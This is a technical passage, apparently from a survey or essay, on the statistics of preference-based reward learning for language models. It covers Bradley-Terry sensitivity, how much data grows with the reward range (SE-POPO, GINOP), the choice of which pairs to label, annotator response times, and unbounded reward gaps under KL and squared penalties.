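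Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect. They call a predicted probability M-sensitive to another probability if its partial derivative with respect to that probability is larger than M in absolute value. In the Bradley-Terry model, with B's preference over C held fixed, the derivative is a ratio of two curvatures:

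change in P(A over B) per unit change in P(A over C) = σ′(gap between A and B) / σ′(gap between A and C)

In the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. It is largest when A and B are close to each other and both are far from C.

Their main theorem is that this sensitivity has no limit. For any M, some preference between C and B makes P(A over B) M-sensitive to P(A over C) whenever the latter is close enough to 1. The theorem covers any model, including Thurstone's, in which the preference probability ranges from 0 to 1 and is a smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing function of the gap. Such a function must flatten at both ends, so converting a probability near 1 back into a gap magnifies small changes without limit. If A and B are close, the magnified change falls on the steep middle of the curve.

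A bounded range limits the sensitivity. The numerator is at most 0.25 and the denominator at least σ′(R), so the sensitivity can't exceed 1/(4σ′(R)), which is 14 for R = 4 and 101 for R = 6. Xu and Kankanhalli describe the choice as a trade-off between modelling dominant preferences and keeping the model robust. They suggest that modelling dominant preferences may be worthwhile when the aim is only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and that weakening them may be better for general-purpose models.

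How serious the problem is depends on whether the extreme probabilities are trustworthy. A rise from 99% to 99.9% makes dissent ten times rarer. If this reflects a real difference in quality, the model should change its prediction for A over B. But if annotators misclick in 1% of comparisons, a preference that should be 99.9% appears as about 99%, and the model can't tell A from B. In their own example, two models learn 98.01% and 99.99% for a preference that is 99% in the data, and their formula then gives predictions of 50% and 99.5% for a pair that the data don't contain. (The paper prints 96% for the second.)

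Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate how common sensitive cases are. By their formula, 7.4% of cases would have a sensitivity above 2, and 0.3% above 10, if the two input probabilities were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. They show that the corresponding share is smaller for the probability of a full ranking of three or more items, and suggest collecting longer rankings. This remedy is weaker than it sounds because the same rewards still imply the same pairwise predictions, even if the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive.

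They tested whether the effect appears in trained language models, using synthetic questions about whether the model preferred dogs, cats or birds. In each dataset the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no question compared the first with the third. They varied how often the second beat the third, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and asked each trained model 200 times for its preference. The models' preference between the first and third animals moved from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the shifts were much more gradual.

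This supports the general idea but not the exact location of the sensitive region. Some of the large shifts occurred outside it, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the models' existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The 5-point steps are also too coarse to locate the region, because under the Bradley-Terry formula, with the first preference at 99%, most of the change (from 0 to 84%) falls between the first two settings.

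To see whether strong preferences are common in practice, researchers ran two public reward models on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the response that people chose a probability of at least 99% in 1,795 pairs (21%). A smaller model based on DeBERTa did so in 167 pairs (2%). The larger model also gave the chosen response a probability below 5% in 1,184 pairs. At most 4,553 pairs had a prediction above 95% in either direction, so annotators disagreed with at least 26% of these predictions. If the predictions were accurate, annotators would have disagreed with fewer than 5%. Many of the larger model's strong preferences must therefore reflect a reward scale that is too wide for these annotators, rather than near-unanimous agreement.

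### When the size of a large gap matters

Large reward gaps make it easy for a system to choose correctly if it only has to pick the best of several answers. When the true gap is 6, a single comparison identifies the better response 99.75% of the time, and the fitted reward can be off by several units without reversing the order. Annotators need about 1,600 comparisons to estimate a true gap of 0.1 precisely enough that the estimate is two standard errors from zero.

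Widely separated pairs can be more useful than close ones for learning the order of responses, because their labels are more reliable. Sun and colleagues make this point with a calculation that assumes rewards for responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution and annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators pick the better response 67.5% of the time when the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 84.3% of the time when it is about 3.2. The advice to compare close responses applies to measuring the size of the gaps between rewards.

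In their best-of-N experiments, Pukdee and colleagues measured how often a reward model ordered test pairs correctly. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with another reward model in place of human annotators, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. Larger N also helped on synthetic data when comparisons were scarce. With 131,072 comparisons, however, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, because a larger N leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses.

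The size of a large reward gap matters when rewards are averaged over prompts. Suppose policy 1 gives a better answer than policy 2 on nine prompts, by 0.7 each, and a worse answer on a tenth, by 6. Policy 1 is better on average, since 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, which is more than 6. If the reward model's only error is to estimate the last gap as 7, policy 2 gets the higher average reward, even though the model orders the two answers correctly on every prompt. With one comparison per prompt, this error raises the average expected loss by only 0.00009.

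The size of the gap also matters in training with a KL penalty. With β = 0.5, a gap of 7 instead of 6 makes the trained policy's odds of choosing the better response 7.4 times as high. Suppose there are only two possible responses. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the trained policy chooses the better one almost every time with either gap, so the difference has no practical effect. But if the reference policy produces the better one once for every million times it produces the other, the trained policy chooses it 14% of the time with a gap of 6 and 55% of the time with a gap of 7. How much an error in a large gap affects the policy therefore depends on how rare the high-scoring response was before training.

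## Must the data needed grow exponentially with the reward range?

The number of comparisons needed to directly measure a single reward gap grows exponentially with the gap, but engineers rarely need to measure a very large one. They want a policy that gives good responses, and it isn't obvious that the data needed for this also grows exponentially with the reward range.

Theorists track the cost with a constant κ, which is one divided by the smallest curvature over the allowed gaps:

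κ = 1/σ′(R) = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

As in the previous section, dividing an error in a preference probability by the curvature gives roughly the error in the reward gap, so κ is the largest factor by which the probability error is multiplied. If rewards lie in [−5, 5], then R = 10 and κ is 22,028, so an error of a thousandth of a percentage point in the probability can correspond to an error of about 0.2 in the reward gap. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a guarantee whose error is proportional to κ needs data proportional to κ², which is 485 million when R = 10.

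### The open problem in online learning

In online preference learning, the policy generates new responses during training, annotators compare them, and the learner updates the policy before the next round. The goal is a policy whose average true reward is within a small ε of the best achievable.

Such a learner has to try responses it is unsure about. Several algorithms from 2024 encourage this with a bonus. They choose a reward function that fits the comparisons well and also gives a high reward to its own optimal policy, so uncertain responses get optimistic estimates and the policy tries them. In every known guarantee for these algorithms, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with R. Xie and colleagues (2024), who proposed one of them, XPO, asked whether any efficient algorithm could avoid this. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*,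 they conjectured that the exponential growth might be unavoidable.

Suppose, for example, that response A is 10 units better than a poor response C, and B is 8 units better than C. Annotators prefer A to C 99.995% of the time and B to C 99.966% of the time. Telling these two rates apart by two standard errors takes about 18,000 comparisons of each response with C. If annotators compare A with B directly, the reward gap is 2 units, and a single comparison identifies the better response 88% of the time.

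Some online methods in effect compare everything with C, by taking one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, and its remaining faults stop showing up in the data.

### Keeping the compared responses close

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* answers the open problem with SE-POPO, an algorithm whose data requirement grows as a power of R. It changes both the bonus and the source of the second response.

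The bonus in SE-POPO is a predicted win rate. For each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how often that function's optimal policy would beat a fixed comparison policy, and favours functions with high win rates. Unlike a reward bonus, which can keep growing with the predicted reward, a win rate can't exceed 1. Implementing the bonus adds one term to the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss.

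The preference regret sums, over rounds, the gap between the best policy's win rate against the comparison policy and the learner's. With this bonus, the regret over T rounds is at most of order √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty, and R doesn't appear in the bound. Here d is the number of features that determine the preference probabilities.

A low preference regret means little if the comparison policy is poor. In the example, a learner that produces B instead of A loses 2 units of reward but only 0.029 percentage points of win rate against C, a ratio of about 6,900 to 1. The key lemma gives a much better ratio when the learner's response is at most 1 unit better than the comparison response:

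reward shortfall ≤ 20R × win-rate shortfall

The proof has three cases. A response that leads the comparison response by at most 1 wins at most 73.1% of the time. If the best response wins at least 80% of the time, the win rates therefore differ by at least 0.05. The reward shortfall can't exceed R, so the ratio of the shortfall to the win-rate difference is at most 20R. The same bound holds if the learner's response wins less than 45% of the time, because the best response always wins at least half. In the remaining cases, both responses lie between 0.5 below and 1.5 above the comparison response, where the curvature is at least 0.149, so the ratio is below 7. With R = 10, the lemma replaces a ratio that can reach the thousands with one of at most 200.

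The learner now needs a comparison policy that is nearly as good as its own, which it doesn't have at the start. SE-POPO builds one in stages. It trains against the reference policy for T rounds, makes the result the new comparison policy, and repeats this about R times. A short run is enough to make progress because beating a weak comparison policy doesn't require precise estimates. For a single prompt, if the best response almost always beats the comparison response and the learner gets within 10 percentage points of that win rate, its response is about 2.2 units better than the comparison response. The proof relies on a gain of only 1 unit per stage. With R = 10, the policy is, with high probability, within 1 unit of the best after nine stages, and the lemma applies to the tenth.

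The total number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With T comparisons in each stage, the chance that a comparison response is still more than 1 unit below the best after all the stages is at most of order R²√(d/T). Such a failure can lower the reward by R units, so T of order dR⁶/ε² keeps the expected loss from such failures below ε. There are about R stages, which raises the power of R in the total from six to seven.

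The next table compares R⁷ with κ², the factor in the amount of data needed under a guarantee whose error is proportional to κ. Both leave out constants, so the table shows rates of growth, not actual sample sizes.

| Range R | R⁷ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 280,000 | 164,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 485 million |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The polynomial becomes smaller than the exponential only once R passes a value between 6 and 7. For narrower ranges, the older guarantees may be just as good. Nobody has shown that the seventh power is necessary.

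### What the language-model experiments tested

The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Training ran for three iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model replaced human annotators. The baselines were XPO and iterative DPO, which explores only through the randomness of the policy. The table gives the results after the third iteration. The same reward model judged the responses for the first two columns, and the public benchmarks used other judges.

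| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO came first on every quality measure, but it beat XPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points under the training reward model, and the table has no error bars. Its larger lead on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to interpret because the researchers used AlpacaEval to choose the weight of each method's bonus. SE-POPO had the highest final score on four of nine academic benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and reading comprehension.

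These runs also tested a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. Calculating the full bonus requires fresh samples from the policy at every step, which was too slow, so the researchers dropped part of it. They prove that the guarantee still holds without that part when β is small. More importantly, both responses came from the latest policy, with no separate comparison policy held fixed for an interval. The bonus weight fell to zero in the third iteration. No experiment varied the reward range, so the results provide little evidence about whether the data needed grows as R⁷ or exponentially.

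A smaller experiment on where the second response comes from is more informative. The researchers ran iterative DPO in two conditions. In the first, both responses came from the current policy, and in the second, one came from the initial model. After two iterations, the win rates against the initial model were almost identical, at 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After three, the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%. The printed rewards for that iteration are −2.63 and −0.02, which contradicts the paper's discussion and main results. They are probably swapped. If so, drawing both responses from the current policy gave an average reward 2.6 units higher and a win rate 1.8 points higher.

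Loss saturation predicts this result for a policy that already beats the initial model nine times out of ten. But the same reward model supplied both the labels and the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

### What preference bandits add

Bandit theory studies the same problem in a simpler setting. A learner repeatedly chooses from a set of items and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best item. In a preference bandit, the learner chooses two items each round and sees only which one wins. Its regret for the round is the best item's reward minus the average reward of the two it chose.

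Suppose each item's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) recount in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that algorithms from 2021 to 2024 had regret bounds of order κd√T after T rounds. The proofs assumed the worst curvature in every round, even though a good learner soon stops choosing pairs whose rewards are far apart.

Researchers had already dealt with a similar problem in logistic bandits, where the learner chooses one item and sees a yes or no, such as whether a user clicks on an advert. Filippi and colleagues (2010) used the worst curvature throughout and got regret proportional to κ√T. Faury and colleagues (2020) and Abeille and colleagues (2021) used the curvature near the items the learner actually chooses, which gives a bound of order d√(σ′T) + κ, where σ′ is the curvature at the best item. A flat curve now helps, because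 regret here counts lost clicks. If users click on the best advert 99.75% of the time, being wrong about its reward hardly changes the number of clicks.

That benefit doesn't carry over to preference bandits, where regret is measured in units of reward and a flat curve at the best choice would make the leading term larger. But a learner choosing two items can do no better than to choose the best item twice. The gap between their rewards is then 0, and the curvature is 1/4, its highest possible value, whatever the range of rewards.

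Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called GINOP. Each round, it keeps every reward function whose loss on the comparisons so far is close to the lowest. It then chooses the pair of items with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement among the kept functions about the difference between the two items' rewards. It is zero when an item is compared with itself, so it pushes the learner towards pairs of different items that both have high estimated rewards.

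The proof uses a simple link between gaps and regret. If two chosen items differ by 6, the worse one is at least 6 units below the best item, so the pair's average is at least 3 units below it. Uninformative comparisons are therefore always expensive, and a learner with low regret can't make many of them. For linear rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues get regret of order

d√T + κd³

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first term matches the known lower bound for this problem, and it is also what a learner would achieve by observing rewards directly. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

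This is true in the limit of unlimited data, but the second term can be larger for a very long time. With the curvature of 1/4 included, the leading term is about 2d√T, which exceeds κd³ only when T is larger than κ²d⁴/4. With ten features and R = 10, that is about 1.2 trillion rounds. Even with R = 4, it is 8 million. A learner can't lose more than 10 units per round when R = 10, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 2.2 million rounds.

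Suppose the learner wants its average regret to be at most 0.1, again with ten features and R = 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound requires about 5 trillion comparisons. The leading term of the new bound requires only 40,000, but the κ term requires 220 million. The new bound greatly reduces the number of comparisons required, but that number still grows exponentially with R.

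The κ term is part of an upper bound, and the matching lower bound covers only d√T, so the κ term may come from the proof rather than the problem. The number of comparisons needed to find the best item in a short list doesn't inherently depend on κ. Suppose the best of 30 items leads every other by at least 1 unit. It then wins each comparison at least 73% of the time, so if the majority of 31 comparisons decides each match in a knock-out tournament, the best item wins the tournament about 99% of the time. That takes 899 comparisons whether R is 2 or 20. A language model can generate far too many responses for a tournament, so a reward model has to use comparisons of some responses to predict the rewards of others. The κ term in the guarantees comes from this generalisation.

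The same issue complicates SE-POPO's result. Its main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards can be linear in a few features while the probabilities are not, because the logistic function is nonlinear. An appendix extends the theorem by replacing d with a more general measure of how hard the preferences are to learn, but it doesn't show that this measure stays small as R grows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) that one standard measure of this kind, the eluder dimension, must grow with κ for logistic models. They had to define a new version, weighted by local curvature, to avoid this growth. SE-POPO's measure differs from the one in that proof, so the proof doesn't refute SE-POPO's result, but the polynomial guarantee is established only under the linear assumption.

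In simulations with 30 items and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials, GINOP had lower regret than its competitors for linear, kernel-based and neural-network rewards, except for MR-LPF, an algorithm for kernel-based rewards that also avoids κ in its leading term and performed about as well. The theorem alone can't explain these results, because with ten features and 2,000 rounds, 2d√T is about 900, while κd³ is at least 4,000 even when κ is 4, its smallest possible value. The results are stronger evidence for choosing informative pairs than for the accuracy of the bound.

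### Fixed datasets

Most reward models are trained on comparisons collected beforehand. The learner can't add comparisons between responses with closer rewards, and in the worst case no algorithm can make up for that. Suppose the dataset contains 500 comparisons with C for each of the earlier responses A and B, which are 10 and 8 units better than C, but none between A and B. There is an 83% chance that no annotator ever chose C. In that case the records for A and B are identical, and any method has to guess which is better. The data needed to tell them apart grow exponentially with the gap between their rewards and C's.

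Real datasets are usually less extreme. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies what can be guaranteed when the pairs come from one reasonable source. An agent takes H steps, each with an unseen reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward of a sequence lies in [0, H]. A fixed behaviour policy generates the two sequences in each pair independently. An annotator prefers the first to the second with probability σ(γΔ), where Δ is the first sequence's total reward minus the second's and γ is a fixed multiplier.

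Their algorithm is deliberately pessimistic. Among the reward and value functions that fit the data, it evaluates the current policy with one that makes the policy look poor compared with the behaviour policy, then improves the policy and repeats. This stops the policy from exploiting actions that look good only because the data rarely contain them. If the function classes are rich enough and the algorithm runs for long enough, the policy falls short of the best one by at most order

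√(1 + 1/α) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)]

with n comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. C measures how much more often the best policy visits any state and action than the behaviour policy does. The constants α and c describe the preference curve over totals between 0 and H.

Ren and Xie note that the leading dependence on H is the same as when each sequence comes with a numerical score. This is accurate if α and c are treated as fixed, as they do. But the range of total rewards is H, so lengthening the task also changes the part of the curve that these constants describe. The smallest slope of the preference probability over that range is γσ′(γH). With γ = 1, it is 1/22,028 for ten steps and about one in 485 million for twenty. Any argument that uses the smallest slope to convert preference errors into reward errors therefore has a factor exponential in H, even if that factor is written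 as a constant.

Shrinking γ as tasks get longer would prevent this, but γ describes how consistently people judge, so an engineer can't choose it freely. With γ = 1/H, the smallest slope is 0.197/H, so the conversion factor is about 5H. This is equivalent to restricting total rewards to [0, 1], which implies the implausibly high error rates described earlier.

Ren and Xie prove two lower bounds, but neither shows that the preference constants are necessary. The first applies to numerical scores and shows that the H² in the error is unavoidable, even with two actions per step and no randomness in the environment. The second shows that about 2^H sequences can be necessary when the label and the objective both depend on every step succeeding. That exponential comes from the rarity of full success, not from the logistic curve.

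The smallest slope also seems too pessimistic for their setting. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the behaviour policy earns 0 or 1 at each step with equal chance, independently. The total rewards of two sequences could differ by as much as 100, where the curvature is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But the standard deviation of the gap is only 7.1, and many pairs differ by much less. With γ = 1, the average curvature over pairs is about 0.055, more than a fifth of its maximum. Comparisons in such a dataset are informative on the whole, and each one reflects many steps at once.

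This case differs from the 500 comparisons with C in how the pairs were drawn. When both responses come from the same policy, some pairs will be close, including pairs of good responses if the policy produces enough of them. Almost no pairs will be close if the dataset always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Between these extremes, an engineer may have a fixed pool of responses but can still decide which pairs annotators see. The simplest rule is to follow Sun and colleagues' advice and compare responses that are close in reward, but this can waste labels on pairs whose reward gap is already well estimated. Picking the pairs with the most uncertain gaps can waste labels too, because many of those gaps will be too wide for an annotator's choice to provide much information.

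A better score multiplies the curvature at the predicted gap by the variance of the model's estimate of that gap. Roughly, it measures how much one label should reduce the uncertainty.

| Predicted gap | Standard deviation of the estimate | Curvature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.235 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A label for the pair in the middle row is about seven times as informative as one for the closest pair and 27 times as informative as one for the widest. The scores are only approximate when the uncertainty is large, because a gap predicted to be 6 might really be 3, and a label would then be far more informative.

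Preference-bandit algorithms also consider whether the items are worth learning about. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe two common approaches: some algorithms choose a promising item first and then look for a suitable opponent, while others rule out items that can no longer be the best and pick an informative pair from the rest. GINOP chooses both items at once. All of these algorithms avoid using labels to measure the exact distance between two poor responses, which matters little for the final policy.

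If a pool contains only excellent and terrible responses, the reward gap between the two groups stays hard to measure even with active choice, although the order within each group can still be learned. Generating new responses, as SE-POPO does, removes this limit because it can add intermediate ones.

### Recording how long annotators take

The calculations so far assume that only the annotator's choice is recorded. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so response times carry information about the size of the gap between the options. Sawarni and colleagues (2025) proposed using them in reward learning.

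The usual model comes from psychology and treats a decision as a random walk. Evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, with random noise of variance 1 per unit of time. The annotator answers when the evidence reaches a for one option or −a for the other. The probability of choosing the better option is then σ(2av), which is the Bradley-Terry model with Δ = 2av. If one chooses the time unit so that a = 1, then v = Δ/2, and the decision time has

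mean = tanh(v)/v

variance = (tanh(v) − v/cosh²(v))/v³

For large gaps, the decision time has a mean close to 2/Δ and a variance close to 8/Δ³. The mean therefore falls slowly as the gap grows, while the share of dissenting choices falls exponentially. Under this model, a choice and its decision time together provide information tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ) about the gap, compared with σ′(Δ) for the choice alone. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to measure a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

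| True gap Δ | Mean decision time | Comparisons, choices only | Comparisons, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 38 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 227 | 33 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1,600 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 88,000 | 80 |

Recording decision time reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1,100 when the reward gap is 10. It doesn't help when the responses are evenly matched, because decision time is longest then and hardly changes with small gaps.

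These figures are a best case. They assume that a is known and the same for everyone, but a cautious annotator waits for more evidence, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The figures also assume that the recorded time covers only the decision. In practice it includes reading, which can take minutes for two long chatbot answers and varies with their length. If reading adds noise with a standard deviation equal to the mean decision time for a tied pair, measuring a gap of 6 takes about 760 comparisons instead of 48, and a gap of 10 takes about 9,100 instead of 80. The number still grows as the fourth power of the gap rather than exponentially, but most of the advantage at moderate gaps is lost. Response times probably suit short video clips, like those that Christiano's contractors judged in a few seconds, better than pages of text.

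The data needed therefore grows exponentially with the reward range when a dataset records only choices and pairs good responses only with much worse ones. A learner can avoid this growth by comparing good responses with each other. SE-POPO does so by improving its comparison policy, and a fixed dataset may do so by drawing both responses from one capable policy. The evidence that such comparisons remove κ entirely is still incomplete for large models that must generalise across responses, because the proofs either assume linear preference probabilities or keep κ in a term that dominates at realistic sample sizes.

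## What goes wrong when rewards have no bound?

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that rewards stay within a finite range R. A standard reward model has no such limit, and without one the logistic loss has no minimum on many datasets. Training then keeps widening the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses until the engineer stops it.

The simplest case is a single comparison in which the annotator chose A over B. The loss, log(1 + e^(−Δ)), falls whenever the gap Δ grows and approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite gap is best. Suppose each step of gradient descent adds s × (1 − σ(Δ)) to the gap, where s is the step size. If the gap starts at 0 and the steps are small, then after t steps

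Δ + e^Δ − 1 ≈ s × t

Once the gap Δ is large, e^Δ is much larger than the other terms on the left, so Δ is roughly log(s × t). With s = 0.1, the gap reaches 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000, 6.9 after 10,000 and 9.2 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in training steps adds about 2.3 to the gap.

The annotator made only one choice, so the difference between 4.6 and 6.9 comes entirely from training the reward model for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. With β = 0.5, the extra training raises the policy's multiplier on the reference policy's odds from about 9,300 to about 990,000. Common optimisers such as Adam widen the reward gap faster, because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which partly cancels the slowdown caused by shrinking gradients.

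### When finite rewards exist

In 1957, Ford found the general condition for the best-fitting rewards to all be finite. As Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, they are finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group won every comparison with the other, adding the same amount to all of the winning group's rewards would leave the gaps within each group unchanged and widen every gap between the groups. This lowers the loss and can be repeated forever.

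Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe the same condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The rewards are finite if one can follow arrows from any item to any other. If A beat B and B beat C, no path leads back from C, and all the gaps between rewards are infinite. If C also beat A once, the arrows form a loop, and the best fit gives all three items the same reward.

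Sometimes only part of the data causes the problem. Suppose A beat B three times and lost once, and both beat C every time. The gap between A and B is then log 3, or 1.10, while C's reward falls without limit. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation. In complete separation, some set of rewards orders every comparison strictly correctly. Butler and Whelan recommend finding the infinite gaps from the graph first, setting those comparisons aside and fitting the rest. Otherwise the fitting algorithm converges slowly or never, and they note that such algorithms usually hit their iteration limit because some estimates aren't finite.

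Bong and Rinaldo (2022) ask how likely Ford's condition is to hold before anyone collects the data. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, they prove a sufficient condition that depends on which items annotators compare and how far apart the true rewards are. If annotators compare every pair of d items equally often, their theorem is satisfied when the total number of comparisons is at least

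κ × (d − 1) × log d

The chance of an infinite estimate is then at most 2/√d, which is 20% for 100 items. For that many items, about 26,000 comparisons are enough to guarantee this bound when R = 4, and about 10 million when R = 10. These numbers are pessimistic because the calculation treats the rewards in every pair as if they were R apart.

Language-model datasets are much sparser. If each response appears in a single comparison and has an independent reward, Ford's condition always fails and every fitted gap is infinite. A real reward model can have finite rewards only because its network uses the same parameters for all responses, so raising one response's reward also changes others.

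### Networks that rank every training pair correctly

Shared parameters no longer keep reward gaps from growing once the network is flexible enough to rank all its training pairs correctly. The reward is the output of a linear layer, so doubling that layer's weights doubles the reward gap in every pair. If every gap already has the right sign, each doubling lowers the loss on every pair.

A few wrongly ranked pairs are enough to stop this kind of growth, because scaling up the gaps raises the loss on those pairs. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the gaps are the same size and the network ranks a share p of its training pairs correctly. The training loss is then lowest when each gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 when p is 90%, 6.9 when it is 99.9%, and infinite when it is 100%. The reward scale therefore depends on how well the network has memorised its training data.

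On new pairs, that scale may be far too wide. If the network ranks 99.9% of its training pairs correctly but only 75% of new ones, a reward gap of 6.9 gives an average loss of 1.73 on the new pairs. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.693, and a gap of 1.1 would give 0.562. Accuracy is 75% at either gap, so an engineer who checks only accuracy won't notice the problem.

More detailed labels don't prevent this either. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study labels that also record how much better one response is, on a scale such as "slightly better" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps between two responses into intervals, one for each label. They prove that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 strictly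 lowers the loss. The loss tends to zero as that number grows, so no finite set of rewards and thresholds minimizes it.

They add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which they say ensures a finite optimum. The penalty restrains pairs with intermediate labels, whose gaps must stay between two thresholds. But a pair with the strongest label only has to exceed the top threshold, and its loss keeps falling as its gap grows. If the network can widen that gap without affecting other pairs, there is still no finite optimum.

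The ordinal model made much smaller mistakes than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained for eight passes over HelpSteer2, a dataset with graded human labels. On the RewardBench test, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. At a gap of 20, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will disagree with its ranking once in 485 million comparisons. The ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by 0.5 points on average and never by more than 2.5. Part of this reduction may reflect a smaller reward scale, because the penalty shrinks the thresholds and the gaps along with them.

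### Near-certain preferences and the KL penalty

If reward gaps are unlimited, a KL penalty can't keep the policy close to the reference policy, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The penalty constrains the policy less as preferences get closer to certainty. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry reward gap Δ is infinite. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. That factor is then infinite for any β, so the policy never produces B, however common B was under the reference policy.

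Small samples make this worse because they are often unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer A to B, there is a 41% chance that four annotators will all choose A.

This problem arises most directly in methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older two-stage procedure is partly protected because its reward model usually underfits, which keeps the gaps between its rewards finite. The procedure would lose this protection if the reward model memorised its data.

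Their alternative replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the reference policy's odds of the winner against the loser. The loss on a comparison is

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss is lowest at a finite value of h and rises beyond it. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the average loss over their choices is lowest at h = (p − 1/2)/β. The table compares this with the result of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward and then training with a KL penalty, using β = 0.5 for both.

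| Share preferring A | Bradley-Terry gap | Factor on the odds, Bradley-Terry | Factor on the odds, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9,801 | 2.66 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 998,001 | 2.71 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

The squared loss makes β effective again, since the log-odds can't move by more than 1/(2β). It does this by rewarding the policy for its chance of winning a comparison, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of for the logarithm of the odds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count this change as an advantage, because it removes the assumption that a single reward for each response can replace pairwise preferences. But it also makes the reward almost the same for a response that loses one time in a hundred and one that loses one time in a thousand. Lowering β raises all the factors in the last column but doesn't change their relative sizes.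 A 99% preference always moves the log-odds 1.6 times as far as an 80% preference, compared with 3.3 times under the Bradley-Terry model.

### Squared penalties

Engineers who want to keep the logistic loss can add a penalty that makes large gaps expensive. For example, with a penalty of 0.05Δ² and m wins for A without a loss, the total is

m × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + 0.05Δ²

After m wins, the best gap is where the push from the comparisons, m × (1 − σ(Δ)), equals the pull of the penalty, 0.1Δ. This gap is 1.63 after one win, 3.36 after ten and 5.25 after a hundred. It can still grow without limit, but only as evidence accumulates. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.2.

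In neural-network training, engineers usually apply the penalty once per comparison, as with the extra loss term in ChatGLM-RLHF. Ten wins then bring ten penalties, so the gap stays at 1.63 no matter how many annotators agree, and the model predicts 83.6% for a unanimous preference. If annotators prefer A 95% of the time, the fitted gap is 1.43, compared with 2.94 without the penalty. The same coefficient can therefore act as a mild prior or as a fairly tight limit, depending on how engineers apply it.

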